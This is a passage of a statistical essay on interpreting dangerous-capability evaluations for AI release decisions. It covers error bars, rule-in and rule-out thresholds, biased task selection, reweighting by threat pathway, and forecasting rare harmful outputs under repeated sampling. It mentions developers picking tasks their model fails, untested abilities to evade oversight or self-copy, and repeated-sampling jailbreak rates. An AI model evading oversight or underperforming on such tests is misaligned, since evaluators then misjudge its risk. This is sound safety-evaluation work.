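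| Rule | These 40 items (43.5% to 46.5%) | Bank of 60 (36% to 54%) | Superpopulation (30% to 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Go | Go | Go |
| Go only after a rule-out | Go | Stop | Stop |
| Stop only after a rule-in | Go | Go | Go |

In this example, the choice of population changes the decision only under the rule-out rule. If the model had scored 55% with similar standard errors, the choice would matter only under the rule-in rule. The company would then stop the release if it used the fixed-item interval, which lies wholly above 50%, and go ahead if it used the superpopulation interval, which includes 50%. A wider interval therefore makes a rule-out rule stricter and a rule-in rule more lenient.

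Under the rule-out rule, the two readings disagree for any score between about 35% and 48%. (These are two-sided intervals, with 2.5% of the error at each end. A one-sided 95% bound for the superpopulation is 57% instead of 60%, and changes none of the calls in the table.)

The score-alone rule gives the same call for every population because it ignores the error bar, but ignoring the error bar is also its weakness. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, study a manufacturing rule that approves a process if an index of its quality reaches 1.33. They prove that if the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval tends to 50% as the sample grows. More data only narrow the range of true values for which the verdict could easily go either way. Jiang and Yang also resampled real measurements of 880 part dimensions. Most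 verdicts were stable, but for about 8% of the dimensions, a repeat would have reversed the verdict more than one time in five.

UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, says in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) that simple acceptance alone can't define a valid decision rule. JCGM reports that tests of measuring instruments commonly add a condition, which lets the inspector use the measured value alone only if two standard errors are at most a third of the permitted error. An evaluator could similarly compare the score alone with the threshold only if two standard errors are below, say, five points. The invented evaluation would meet this condition for its own 40 items, where two standard errors are 1.6 points, but not for the superpopulation, where they are 15.

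### Who has to prove what?

JCGM illustrates guarded rejection with speeding tickets. The limit is 100 km/h, the radar has a standard error of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure before they accuse anyone, so they ticket only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more. This gives drivers the benefit of the doubt, which a factory does not get when it has to show that its parts meet a specification. Under the default rule of one international standard, a part's measured value must be inside the limit by two standard errors, which leaves at most a 2.3% chance that the part is outside it.

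A developer who wants to release a model without special safeguards is in the same position as the factory. Shah and colleagues treat dangerous capability evaluations as evidence for an inability argument, which is an argument that the model can't cause the harm in question. They favour precaution because developers have to prepare for severe harm before there is clear evidence that models can cause it. If the developer has to make that argument, doubt counts against release, so the rule-out rule is the natural choice.

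Anthropic classed most of its tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as rule-out evaluations, where a score above the threshold doesn't by itself rule the capability in. Rule-in evaluations have a higher bar, and one pair of virology tests had both bars. A score below 50% ruled the capability out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. (The model scored 85% and 91%, on measures that gave it five attempts. The company released it with the safeguards that this level of capability required.)

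The relative cost of the two mistakes determines how much doubt is tolerable. Suppose that a false go is R times as bad as a false stop. Releasing the model is then the better choice if

R × (chance that the true score is at or above the threshold) < chance that it is below

With a bell-shaped error and little prior information, JCGM's formula for the chance on the right is Φ((threshold − score)/standard error), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the invented model it gives:

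| Population | Chance that the true score is 50% or more | Release is the better choice if a false go is |
|---|---|---|
| These 40 items | Practically zero | Worse by any realistic factor |
| Bank of 60 | 13% | Less than 7 times as bad |
| Superpopulation | 25% | Less than 3 times as bad |

A company that considers a false go ten times as bad as a false stop should release this model if the decision is about only the 40 items, but hold it back if the decision is about the bank or the superpopulation.

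Each rule corresponds to a value of R. Using the score alone is right if the two mistakes are equally bad. A rule-out with a 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of a false go, so it is right if a false go is 39 times as bad as a false stop. A rule-in with the same interval is right if a false stop is 39 times as bad as a false go. That weighting is hard to defend for a weapons capability, but it might suit a regulator who wants to fine a developer for having released a model above the threshold. A population score of 55% with a standard error of seven or eight points could reasonably justify blocking a release without justifying a fine.

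The factor of three for the superpopulation is less reliable than it looks, because it holds only if the tasks the model meets after release resemble further items by the same authors. A release decision is what Deming called an analytic problem, and he thought statisticians have "only weak conditional formulas" for weighing the two possible mistakes in such problems.

The rule also affects what a developer gains from a bigger test. With 10 items instead of 40, the superpopulation standard error would be about 15 points. Under a rule-in rule with a one-sided 95% bound, the model could score almost 75% and still be released, so a developer would benefit from a small, imprecise test. Under a rule-out rule with the same bound, the model would have to score about 25% or less to be released, so the developer would have a reason to pay for more items.

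### The chance of releasing a model at the threshold

An evaluator can also work out, before running any tests, how often a rule would release a model of a given ability. Quality inspectors call the result an operating characteristic curve. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample of n parts from a delivery, or lot, and accepts the lot if at most c are defective. The curve gives the chance of acceptance for each share of defective parts in the lot. In a capability test, a task the model solves corresponds to a defective part, and releasing the model corresponds to accepting the lot.

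There are two such curves, depending on what the sample represents. In SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans*, a Type A sample is meant to represent a single finite lot, and a Type B sample is meant to represent a series of lots or a practically infinite one. Deming credits Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, who published standard inspection tables in 1944, with clearly recognising the distinction between enumerative and analytic studies. That distinction survives in international standards. According to Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, one part of the ISO series on this kind of sampling covers a continuing series of lots from an identifiable process, and another covers isolated lots.

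For Type A, a lot of N units contains D defective ones, and the chance of acceptance comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

P(accept) = sum over i from 0 to c of [C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i)] / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and equals zero if b is larger than a. For Type B, each unit is defective with probability p, independently of the others, and the binomial distribution applies:

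P(accept) = sum over i from 0 to c of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Suppose a model reliably solves exactly half of all tasks and never solves the others, and the company will release it if it solves at most 18 of the 40 tasks in the test. If the 40 are a random draw from a bank of N = 60 tasks, the model can solve D = 30 of the tasks in the bank. It will be released if at least 12 of those 30 are among the 20 tasks left out of the test, which has a 20.6% chance of happening. If the population is unlimited, p is one half and the chance of release is 31.8%. If the 40 tasks are the whole population, the model solves 20 of them and the company never releases it.

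The same calculation for a weaker and a stronger model fills in more of the curve:

| Share of all tasks that the model solves | Chance of release if the 40 are the population | If they come from a bank of 60 (Type A) | If the population is unlimited (Type B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 92% | 79% |
| 50% | 0% | 21% | 32% |
| 60% | 0% | 0.06% | 3.9% |

The column for the 40 tasks is what the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* calls the ideal curve. It drops straight from certain acceptance to certain rejection, and a buyer can get it only by inspecting every part. The other curves slope, and Type B slopes more gently than Type A. For the model that solves 60% of tasks, the chance of release is about 60 times as high under Type B. Inspectors often use the binomial formula for finite lots because it is easier to compute, but *Improved binomial and Poisson approximations to the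 Type-A operating characteristic function* (2019) calls the approximation inadequate.

Inspectors call the chance of rejecting a good lot the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives their customary values as 5% and 10%. These values protect the supplier better than the customer, which may be acceptable for products like bolts. A company testing for dangerous capabilities would presumably want the consumer's risk to be the lower of the two, since the consumers are everyone the model could harm.

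An operating characteristic curve gives the probability that a model would be cleared, given its true ability. Nobody knows that ability on the day of the decision, so the company can't use the curve to work out how likely it is that a model with a given score is dangerous. The curve is useful for designing a test, because the parties can say in advance which levels of quality would be intolerable. Once the result is in, Göb and colleagues recommend a Bayesian probability that starts from the observed number of defects, and they regard the two probabilities as complementary. If a model reliably solves some tasks and never the rest, and it solved 18 of 40, then with an unlimited population of tasks and a prior that treats every ability as equally likely, there is a 27% chance that it can solve more than half of the population. Göb and colleagues want the prior to come from accumulated test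 data or a careful survey of experts. For a new AI model, the prior might come from earlier models' scores, but if those models were weaker, it would make a dangerous successor look safer than it is.

### When the model solves nothing

If a model fails every run, the evaluator can ask how capable it could be and still fail them all. When each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

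upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For the superpopulation, the independent attempts are the 40 items, which gives the earlier bound of about 7% (7.2% before rounding). For the fixed items, they are the 400 runs, which gives a bound of 0.75%. If the items are a random draw from a bank of 60, and the model solves each task either always or never, the bound is two tasks in the bank, or 3.3%. If the model could solve three of the 60, the chance of drawing none of them would be less than 1 in 25.

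The upper bounds of 7.2% and 0.75% hold however the model's ability is spread over the items. The worst case for the superpopulation is a model that always solves a few kinds of item and never the rest, while for the fixed items it is a model with the same small chance on every item. If the model could solve only one item, it could succeed on that item 26% of the time and still have a 5% chance of failing all ten runs, but its average over the 40 items would be only 0.65%. Even with an average this low, an attacker could therefore succeed at one of the tasks after a few tries.

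Whether zero successes amount to a rule-out depends on the threshold as well as the population:

| Threshold | Fixed items, bound 0.75% | Bank of 60, bound 3.3% | Superpopulation, bound 7.2% | Unsolved items needed to rule out the superpopulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | 29 |
| 5% | Ruled out | Ruled out | Not ruled out | 59 |
| 1% | Ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | 299 |

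The insider example from Gekker and colleagues used a threshold of 10%, so 40 unsolved items would be barely enough. With a single run at each item, one solved item would raise the superpopulation bound to 11.3%. If the 40 items belonged to eight families of five, and a model that could solve one member of a family could solve them all, the test would contain only eight independent attempts, and the bound would be 31% even with none solved.

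### Forty-five programming problems

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 hard programming problems, or 46.7%, which is close enough to the 50% threshold for the choice of population to matter. Anthropic reported no interval and no results for individual problems. If 21 is the average over the ten trials that the threshold called for, the published figures still limit how wide both intervals can be.

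The total variance, B + W, is 0.467 × 0.533, or about 0.249. The split between B and W is unknown, but every possible split implies a pair of intervals:

| Between-item share of the variance | 95% interval for these 45 problems | 95% interval for further problems of the kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every problem equally hard for the model) | 42.1% to 51.3% | 42.1% to 51.3% |
| 0.30 (lowest on the GAIA agent benchmark) | 42.8% to 50.5% | 37.8% to 55.5% |
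| 0.59 (lowest on the LeetCode problems) | 43.7% to 49.6% | 35.1% to 58.2% |
| 0.95 (highest on the LeetCode problems) | 45.6% to 47.7% | 32.4% to 60.9% |
| 1 (every run of a problem gives the same result) | 46.7% exactly | 32.1% to 61.2% |

The interval for further problems includes 50% in every row. An average of 21 out of 45 over ten trials cannot rule out a population score of 50%, whatever the pattern of results, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the unpublished data. The fixed-item interval excludes 50% if the between-item share is above about 0.48. All the models in the LeetCode study met that condition, but some of the agents tested on GAIA did not. The test therefore probably rules out a score of 50% on the 45 problems themselves, but this is unconfirmed.

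The fixed-item reading fits Anthropic's wording of the threshold, which refers to "these 45 problems". It also fits the problems' origin, since the 45 are all the hard problems in SWE-bench Verified rather than a sample of them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI hired programmers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen problems from the original benchmark, discarded 68% for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults, and kept as many of the remaining hard ones as possible.

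The screening makes the wider population hard to identify. About 22% of the 1,699 problems, or some 380, were rated as taking more than an hour, and only about one in eight of these survived the screening. The intervals in the last column are a reasonable start if the population is hard, clearly described and fairly graded problems from the same 12 software projects. But nobody drew a sample from the population of hard problems as programmers meet them, including those with vague descriptions.

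Although this call was close, a false go on the 45 problems would have changed little. The capability threshold behind the test was only a checkpoint, and Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security standard in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached it. The company released Claude Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 anyway, so the safeguards that a false go might have skipped were already in place.

The harder decision was whether the model had reached the next level, at which it could replace a junior researcher. On one suite of research tasks, it passed most of the thresholds. For example, it sped up one piece of code 252-fold, where the threshold was 100-fold, but it passed only 69% of the complex tests for a new compiler, where the threshold was 90%. The company had decided in advance that the staff survey would rule out the next level if fewer than half of the participants thought the model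 could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity gain was below threefold. Both conditions held. The median gain was twofold, and no participant called the model a complete replacement, though two called it a near-complete one, with caveats.

Anthropic also judged that the model would lose coherence over several weeks of work and lacked a researcher's judgement about the wider situation. It then made the threshold somewhat less important by promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded this one. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The width of the error bar matters much less when a company will take the same precaution on either side of a threshold.

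### How large a safety margin?

When the call does matter, an obvious remedy is to demand a score some distance below the threshold. The distance has to suit the population. Suppose that the company accepts at most a 5% chance of releasing a model that reliably solves half of all tasks. The exact distributions give these limits for a test of 40:

| Population | Most tasks the model may solve | Chance of releasing a model that solves 50% of the population | Chance of releasing one that solves 40% |
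|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 tasks themselves | 19 | 0% | 100% |
| A bank of 60 | 16 | 2.7% | 61% |
| Unlimited | 14 | 4.0% | 32% |

The last column shows the drawback of the margin. A model that solves 40% of an unlimited population of tasks is well below the threshold, but the company would hold it back two times out of three. To have about a 90% chance of release, a model could solve no more than about 27% of such tasks.

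More data of the right kind can reduce this margin. In the manufacturing example of Jiang and Yang, limiting the risk of wrongly approving a process at the limit to 5% means raising the required index from 1.33 to 1.62 with 32 measurements, and this margin shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. For a population score in a capability test, the corresponding number is the number of items. With the invented model's variances and a one-sided 95% bound, the margin is about 12 points for 40 items. Reducing it to five points, which would let a score of 45% through, takes about 250 items. For the fixed-item score, the margin is 1.3 points, and more runs would shrink it further.

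A single margin, such as "five points below the threshold", would therefore be more than enough for one estimand and far too small for the other. The company should also fix the margin before seeing the score, because afterwards it can always choose one that gives the decision it wants.

A test's designers can also build the margin into the threshold. For one suite of research tasks, Anthropic set what it called a conservative threshold of 0.6, low enough for the company to be confident that any model scoring below it lacked the capability. The model's score of 0.604 therefore led to closer scrutiny rather than an automatic stop. But outsiders can't tell how much of the margin was for sampling error and how much was for doubt about what level of skill is dangerous. JCGM separates the two, noting that in food safety and environmental protection the limit itself may be uncertain, and that this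 is unrelated to the uncertainty of a measurement. Adding items to a test therefore can't reduce doubt about what level of skill is dangerous.

An evaluator can reserve extra data collection for models whose first result is unclear, instead of accepting a wide margin for every model. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a lot of 1,000 parts. In the simpler plan, the buyer inspects 134 parts and accepts the lot if at most three are defective. In the second, the buyer inspects 88 parts, accepts the lot if at most one is defective, and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the buyer inspects another 88 and accepts the lot if the two samples contain at most four defective parts in total. Both plans have about a 7.8% chance of accepting a lot in which 5% of parts are defective, but the second needs fewer inspections on average.

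For a capability test, this means reserving a second set of items for models that score near the threshold. A population score requires new items, not more runs of the first set. According to the chapter, such plans are impractical when each inspection takes a long time, which could be a problem for tasks that take an agent hours.

### More than one test

How a company combines its test results also changes the risks. The virology and biology tests of Claude Opus 4.5 used several methods. On four sets of laboratory questions, a model reached the threshold only if it matched human experts on all four, and Opus 4.5 fell short on the questions about scientific figures. On a test of designing DNA that evades screening, success with any one of ten pathogens would have been enough. Opus 4.5 also passed the lower threshold on three of six computational tasks, but Anthropic did not say how many passes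 would have decided the result.

If an alarm requires high scores on every test, one low score is enough to clear a dangerous model. Suppose a model is exactly at the human-level threshold on four tests with independent errors, and the company compares the scores with the threshold without allowing for error. Each score has an even chance of reaching the threshold, so all four reach it only one time in 16. If the company instead uses a proper rule-out with a 5% error rate on each of five such tests, and one rule-out is enough for release, it would still release a model at every threshold 23% of the time.

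If the company instead releases a model only when every test rules the capability out, the risk of a false go stays at 5% or less. But false stops accumulate, at a rate that depends on the population. Suppose the company runs five tests of 40 tasks each on a model that reliably solves 40% of the tasks in every test. If the tasks are the population, the model solves 16 on each test and the company always releases it. If the population is unlimited and the limit is 14, the model must solve at most 14 tasks on all five tests. It has a 32% chance of doing so on each, so the company releases it 0.3% of the time. To reduce false stops, the company would have to build much larger tests, accept a higher risk of a false go on each one, or decide which of the five capabilities a threat actor needs.

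## Can the test items stand for the tasks a threat actor would attempt?

An attacker's tasks come from sources such as the software a company happens to run, which differ from the source of the test items. These tasks may be easier or harder for the model than the test items, and neither error bar on the invented model's 45% accounts for that difference.

### How tasks get into a test

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. Its example uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. These are easy to mark automatically, because the model either finds the string or doesn't. An attack on a power company has no such string, and might take weeks and involve deceiving employees.

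Safety, cost and ease of marking all influence which tasks get into a test, and each can affect how well a model does. Leaving out long, vague tasks probably raises the score, but other choices lower it. Test authors have little reason to include items that every model already solves, and Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer under commercial pressure may prefer tasks that its model does badly. Cutting off the internet as a precaution also matters because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, real attackers usually have full access.

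Three separate errors can come between a score and the ability that worries the evaluator:

- Sampling error comes from luck in the runs and in the choice of items from whatever population supplied them. The usual error bars measure only this.
- Coverage error arises when that population lacks some threat-relevant tasks or has them in the wrong proportions. A test on office networks has this error if attackers would also go after factory control systems.
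- Measurement failure occurs when the scores reflect something other than the intended capability. A model may be able to attack the factory but fail the test because the evaluator left out a tool that any attacker would install.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists missing tools, conflicting prompts, rigid marking and unwarranted refusals among the reasons why scores understate what a model can do. Scores can also overstate it if the model saw the items in training. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, gives the hypothetical example of a programming benchmark with items from a popular tutorial site. Adding more items from the same site would narrow the interval around the score without making the score a better measure of programming ability.

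Test items may not cover some dangerous capabilities at all. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, sorted by the capabilities listed in the European Union's AI Act. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI autonomously. Developers have private tests for some of these abilities, but no statistical method could use the public questions to estimate a success rate for self-copying. Attacks that nobody has invented yet are even harder to test for. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch for them after release and be ready to take the model offline, which is impossible once other people have downloaded it.

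### The error in a hand-picked sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the difference between a sample's average and the average of the finite population it belongs to. The formula holds however the sample came about. Suppose that attackers might attempt any of N tasks and that n of these are in the test. Let R be 1 for a task in the test and 0 for any other, let p be the model's success rate on a task, and let f = n/N. The score is the average of R × p over all N tasks, divided by f. Subtracting the average of p leaves the covariance of R and p, again divided by f. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and so

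score − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of p across all N tasks and ρ is the correlation between R and p. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is negative if the tasks in the test tend to be ones that the model finds hard.

Suppose the test contains 40 of 10,000 tasks, and the model always solves half of the 10,000 and never solves the rest. Then σ is 0.5, the square root is 15.8, and a correlation of −0.02 gives an error of −0.02 × 15.8 × 0.5, or about −16 points. The model scores 34%, although its true average is 50%. The usual 95% interval runs from about 20% to 49%, so an evaluator with a threshold of 50% would wrongly conclude that the model is below it.

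The evaluator could not detect the problem from the 40 results alone. Meng explains that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because R is 1 for every task in it. If the evaluator could estimate ρ that way, they could calculate the error and subtract it.

Here, even a correlation of −0.02 means that a task the model fails was almost twice as likely to be included as one it solves. The lowest possible value, about −0.063, would require a test containing only tasks that the model fails. By Meng's measure of effective sample size, these 40 tasks are equivalent to about 10 randomly drawn ones.

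A random draw of 40 tasks would also produce some correlation by luck, typically about 0.01 in either direction, and the ordinary error bar allows for that. With hand-picked tasks, the correlation need not average out to zero. Adding 360 more tasks with the same preference for hard ones would leave the score near 34% but shrink the interval to about 30% to 39%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 40 tasks, the shift is about two standard errors, so nominal 95% intervals would still contain the truth about half the time, but with 400 tasks it is more than six standard errors, and they would almost never contain it.

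Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Supporters of Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report their preference in a large survey, and the correlation between supporting him and reporting a preference was about −0.005. With that correlation, 2.3 million answers are no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election showed the true result, and suggests using such figures as a guide to future surveys. The closest equivalent for AI would be comparing released models' scores with what attackers later managed to do with them, but no count of attacks is nearly as complete as an election result.

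The formula also assumes that the tested tasks are on the list and that their scores are right. A capture-the-flag puzzle that no attacker would attempt is not on the list, so an evaluator who uses one also has to consider how it differs from the listed tasks.

### Measured gaps

Researchers can measure part of the gap by comparing familiar test items with altered or more realistic tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares 89 programming tasks with versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. Success rates were lower on the altered versions, by 13.3 points in one comparison and 15.8 in the other, with the same software around the models. The suspected cause is that models have become too closely fitted to well-known benchmarks, and the study found base models (models before their final training) that could reproduce complete test questions and reference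 answers. The altered tasks may also be a little harder, which would explain some of the drop. Either way, an interval calculated from the original 89 tasks does not account for a drop this large. In a dangerous capability evaluation, familiarity makes the score too high, so it is more likely to cause a false stop than a false go.

Two biology studies tested whether language models help novices, one on computer-based tasks and the other in the laboratory. In the computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt practical work over eight weeks. A random half could use language models as well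 as the internet, and the others had only the internet. The main measure was completing three tasks that together represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate is for a superpopulation of laboratory tasks, based on five of them.

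The screen and laboratory studies used different people and tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough indication of the gap. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, so its low completion rate is weak evidence about what people could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmarks often overestimate how useful AI systems are in practice. In one of its examples, an agent wrote code that worked, but people still needed considerable effort to fix the documentation, formatting and quality. An attacker might not care about these, because malicious code only has to work. The gap between benchmark results and practical usefulness may therefore be smaller for attacks than for ordinary jobs.

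### Reweighting by threat pathway

If a test has the right kinds of task in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can reweight the results. Gelman and Carlin (2000), in *Poststratification and weighting adjustments*, describe how pollsters do this. They sort respondents into cells, such as age groups, and combine the cells' averages according to each cell's share of the real population. If cell j has a population share Wⱼ, and its nⱼ respondents have an average yⱼ and a variance sⱼ², then

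estimate = sum of Wⱼ × yⱼ

standard error = √(sum of Wⱼ² × sⱼ²/nⱼ)

In a capability evaluation, the cells could be threat pathways, the different ways of causing the harm. Suppose that the invented model's 40 items cover three of them:

| Pathway | Items | Model's average | Share of the test | Assumed share of attackers' attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws | 20 | 75% | 50% | 70% |
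| Moving through a network | 12 | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Finding new flaws | 8 | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Score with these shares | | | 45% | 57.5% |

The model's answers haven't changed, but its score is now above the 50% threshold. The standard error is about 7 points. It may be slightly higher, because the eight unsolved items add nothing to the formula even though the model might solve others like them. If the other two pathways keep their two-to-one ratio, the score reaches 50% once known flaws make up about 57% of attempts.

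The shares are the hardest part to obtain. Records of past attacks include only those that somebody noticed, and attackers carried out most of those attacks without the new model's help. The shares may also depend on the model, since attackers will move to whichever pathway it makes easier.

Reweighting also requires the test to cover every pathway and represent each one fairly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states these conditions for machine-learning models in general. The reference data must include every value of the weighting attributes that occurs in the target population, and those attributes must relate to the outcomes in the same way in the data and the population. Reweighting cannot correct for a pathway that has no items. If attackers exploit known flaws in old factory equipment but the test uses office software, the 75% may be wrong no matter how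 carefully the evaluator chooses the 70%.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows this problem in mathematics tests. The study used results on an established set of questions to predict a model's performance on two altered sets, adjusting for observable differences. Both predictions were too high, and the error was larger when the logic of the questions had changed than when only surface details, such as the numbers, had changed.

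Gelman and Carlin recommend fine cells, because it is then more plausible that the sampled members of a cell resemble the rest. But splitting 40 items into 20 cells would leave only two in each, and the estimate would be very noisy. Meng adds that unequal weights increase the error unless they reduce the correlation by enough to compensate, and that they rarely reduce it to the level of a random sample.

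### Choosing a route and completing a plan

Reweighting still produces an average, which may matter little to an attacker who can choose a route. Suppose a model succeeds 5%, 5% and 60% of the time on three routes to the same harm. The mean is 23%, but an attacker who knows which route is easiest succeeds 60% of the time. Adding seven more routes with a 5% success rate would lower the mean to 10.5% without lowering that attacker's success rate.

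An attacker who doesn't know which route is easiest and picks one at random succeeds 23% of the time. One who can try each route once, with independent results, has a 64% chance that at least one works. The maximum is therefore the right target for a well-informed attacker with a single attempt, but it is too low for an attacker with several.

The maximum is also harder to estimate. Suppose that all three routes have a true success rate of 5%, and the evaluator runs each of them ten times. The highest of the three observed rates will be about 11% on average, because the evaluator is picking the luckiest result. Fresh runs on the chosen route would remove this bias. Coverage is a bigger problem, since leaving out one route can change the maximum completely while hardly affecting the mean. Meng's formula doesn't help because it applies to averages, and defining a similar measure for a maximum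 is an open problem.

In draft guidance, NIST accepts that high-stakes assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behaviour, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The comment recommends that evaluators report worst-case outcomes as well as averages, because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

When a plan has several necessary steps, the average can make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of five steps completes the whole plan 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If they aren't, the figure could be anywhere from 50%, if no attempt fails at more than one step, to 90%, if the same attempts fail at every step. In the laboratory trial, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded at growing cells, one of the three core tasks, but only 5.2% completed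 all three.

A second try at each step would raise the five-step plan's success rate from 59% to 95%, provided the attacker can tell when a step has failed and failing has no lasting consequences, such as alerting the target. A person may also do some of the steps without help, like the insider who could already program, and the model's score on those steps then hardly matters. Gekker and colleagues note that most threats either need several capabilities or have several paths to harm.

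If there are several routes, each with several steps, the evaluator should work out the chance of completing each route and then find the highest. Averaging the scores on items pooled from all the routes gives neither number.

### Rare successes in many attempts

If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and 95% in 300. Whether an attacker can make that many attempts depends on the task. A hacker with a private copy of the target software can cheaply run thousands of attacks on it and see at once whether one has worked. A laboratory procedure may take weeks, and a novice may not recognise success.

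The same arithmetic applies to a developer with many users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one query in a million and receives a million queries a day. It gives one such answer a day on average, and has a 63% chance of giving at least one on any given day.

They also measured how often repetition reveals harmful answers by giving 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. With randomness switched off and one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomness on, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the safest of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These figures measure whether a model will comply with a request, not whether it can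 complete a difficult attack, but a test with few runs can miss either.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such events from a small test. They call the chance p that a query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. The largest of these probabilities matters more to them than the average, and it tends to grow with the number of queries. Their method assumes that, for the most effective queries, −log(−log p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. So if p is written as a power of ten, every tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by the same number.

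Suppose that the most effective query in 100 typically works one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most effective in 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so each further step divides it by 1.5:

| Number of queries | Typical success rate of the most effective one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
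| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The actual method fits the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Jones and colleagues tried it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast how effective the best of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. With a margin of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1.7% could mean anything from 0.17% to 17%. That may still be precise enough to show that a large release isn't safe just because a test produced no harmful answers.

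The method extrapolates to a larger number of queries, but not to different kinds of queries. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and they say that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Their forecasts therefore apply to a larger sample from the same superpopulation. They also didn't check forecasts beyond 1,000 times the number of test queries.

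Agentic tests are also difficult in practice because the forecast needs accurate estimates of very small probabilities, and ten runs of an item can't distinguish a success rate of 1% from zero. For harmful answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. This depends on making the behaviour common without changing its nature, which seems much harder for succeeding at a long hacking task than for agreeing to a request.

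### When failing an easier task is enough

A test doesn't have to represent attackers' tasks in order to rule out a capability. If every route to the harm includes a certain step, the chance of completing a plan can't be higher than the chance of completing that step, whether or not the steps are independent. And if a proxy task is at least as easy as the real step, then

chance of causing the harm ≤ chance of completing the real step ≤ chance of completing the proxy

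If a proxy task is easier than the real attack, a model that reliably fails the proxy is too weak for the attack, even if the two tasks are quite different. Goemans and colleagues use this reasoning to advise developers to start with the least sophisticated abilities that could cause harm, since a model that can't help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous with harder ones.

*Safety Cases* (2024) lists what such an argument requires. A red team, which plays the part of the attacker, must identify the strategies that could cause the harm and design proxy tasks that a model capable of those strategies could not fail. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training on examples such as human solutions), and the fine-tuning must reliably bring out the model's abilities. The model must also remain incapable during use, even if it learns or people modify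 it. Finally, the red team must be about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI systems themselves. This condition is the coverage problem again, because a route that the red team missed may avoid the tested step.

A proxy task may be harder than the real task it stands for. Experts write capture-the-flag challenges to be difficult, while a real company may have left an old server with its default password. A model could fail the challenges and still get into the server. Goemans and colleagues want developers to justify their choice of tasks with expert opinion, or with experiments showing how people of different skill levels perform on them.

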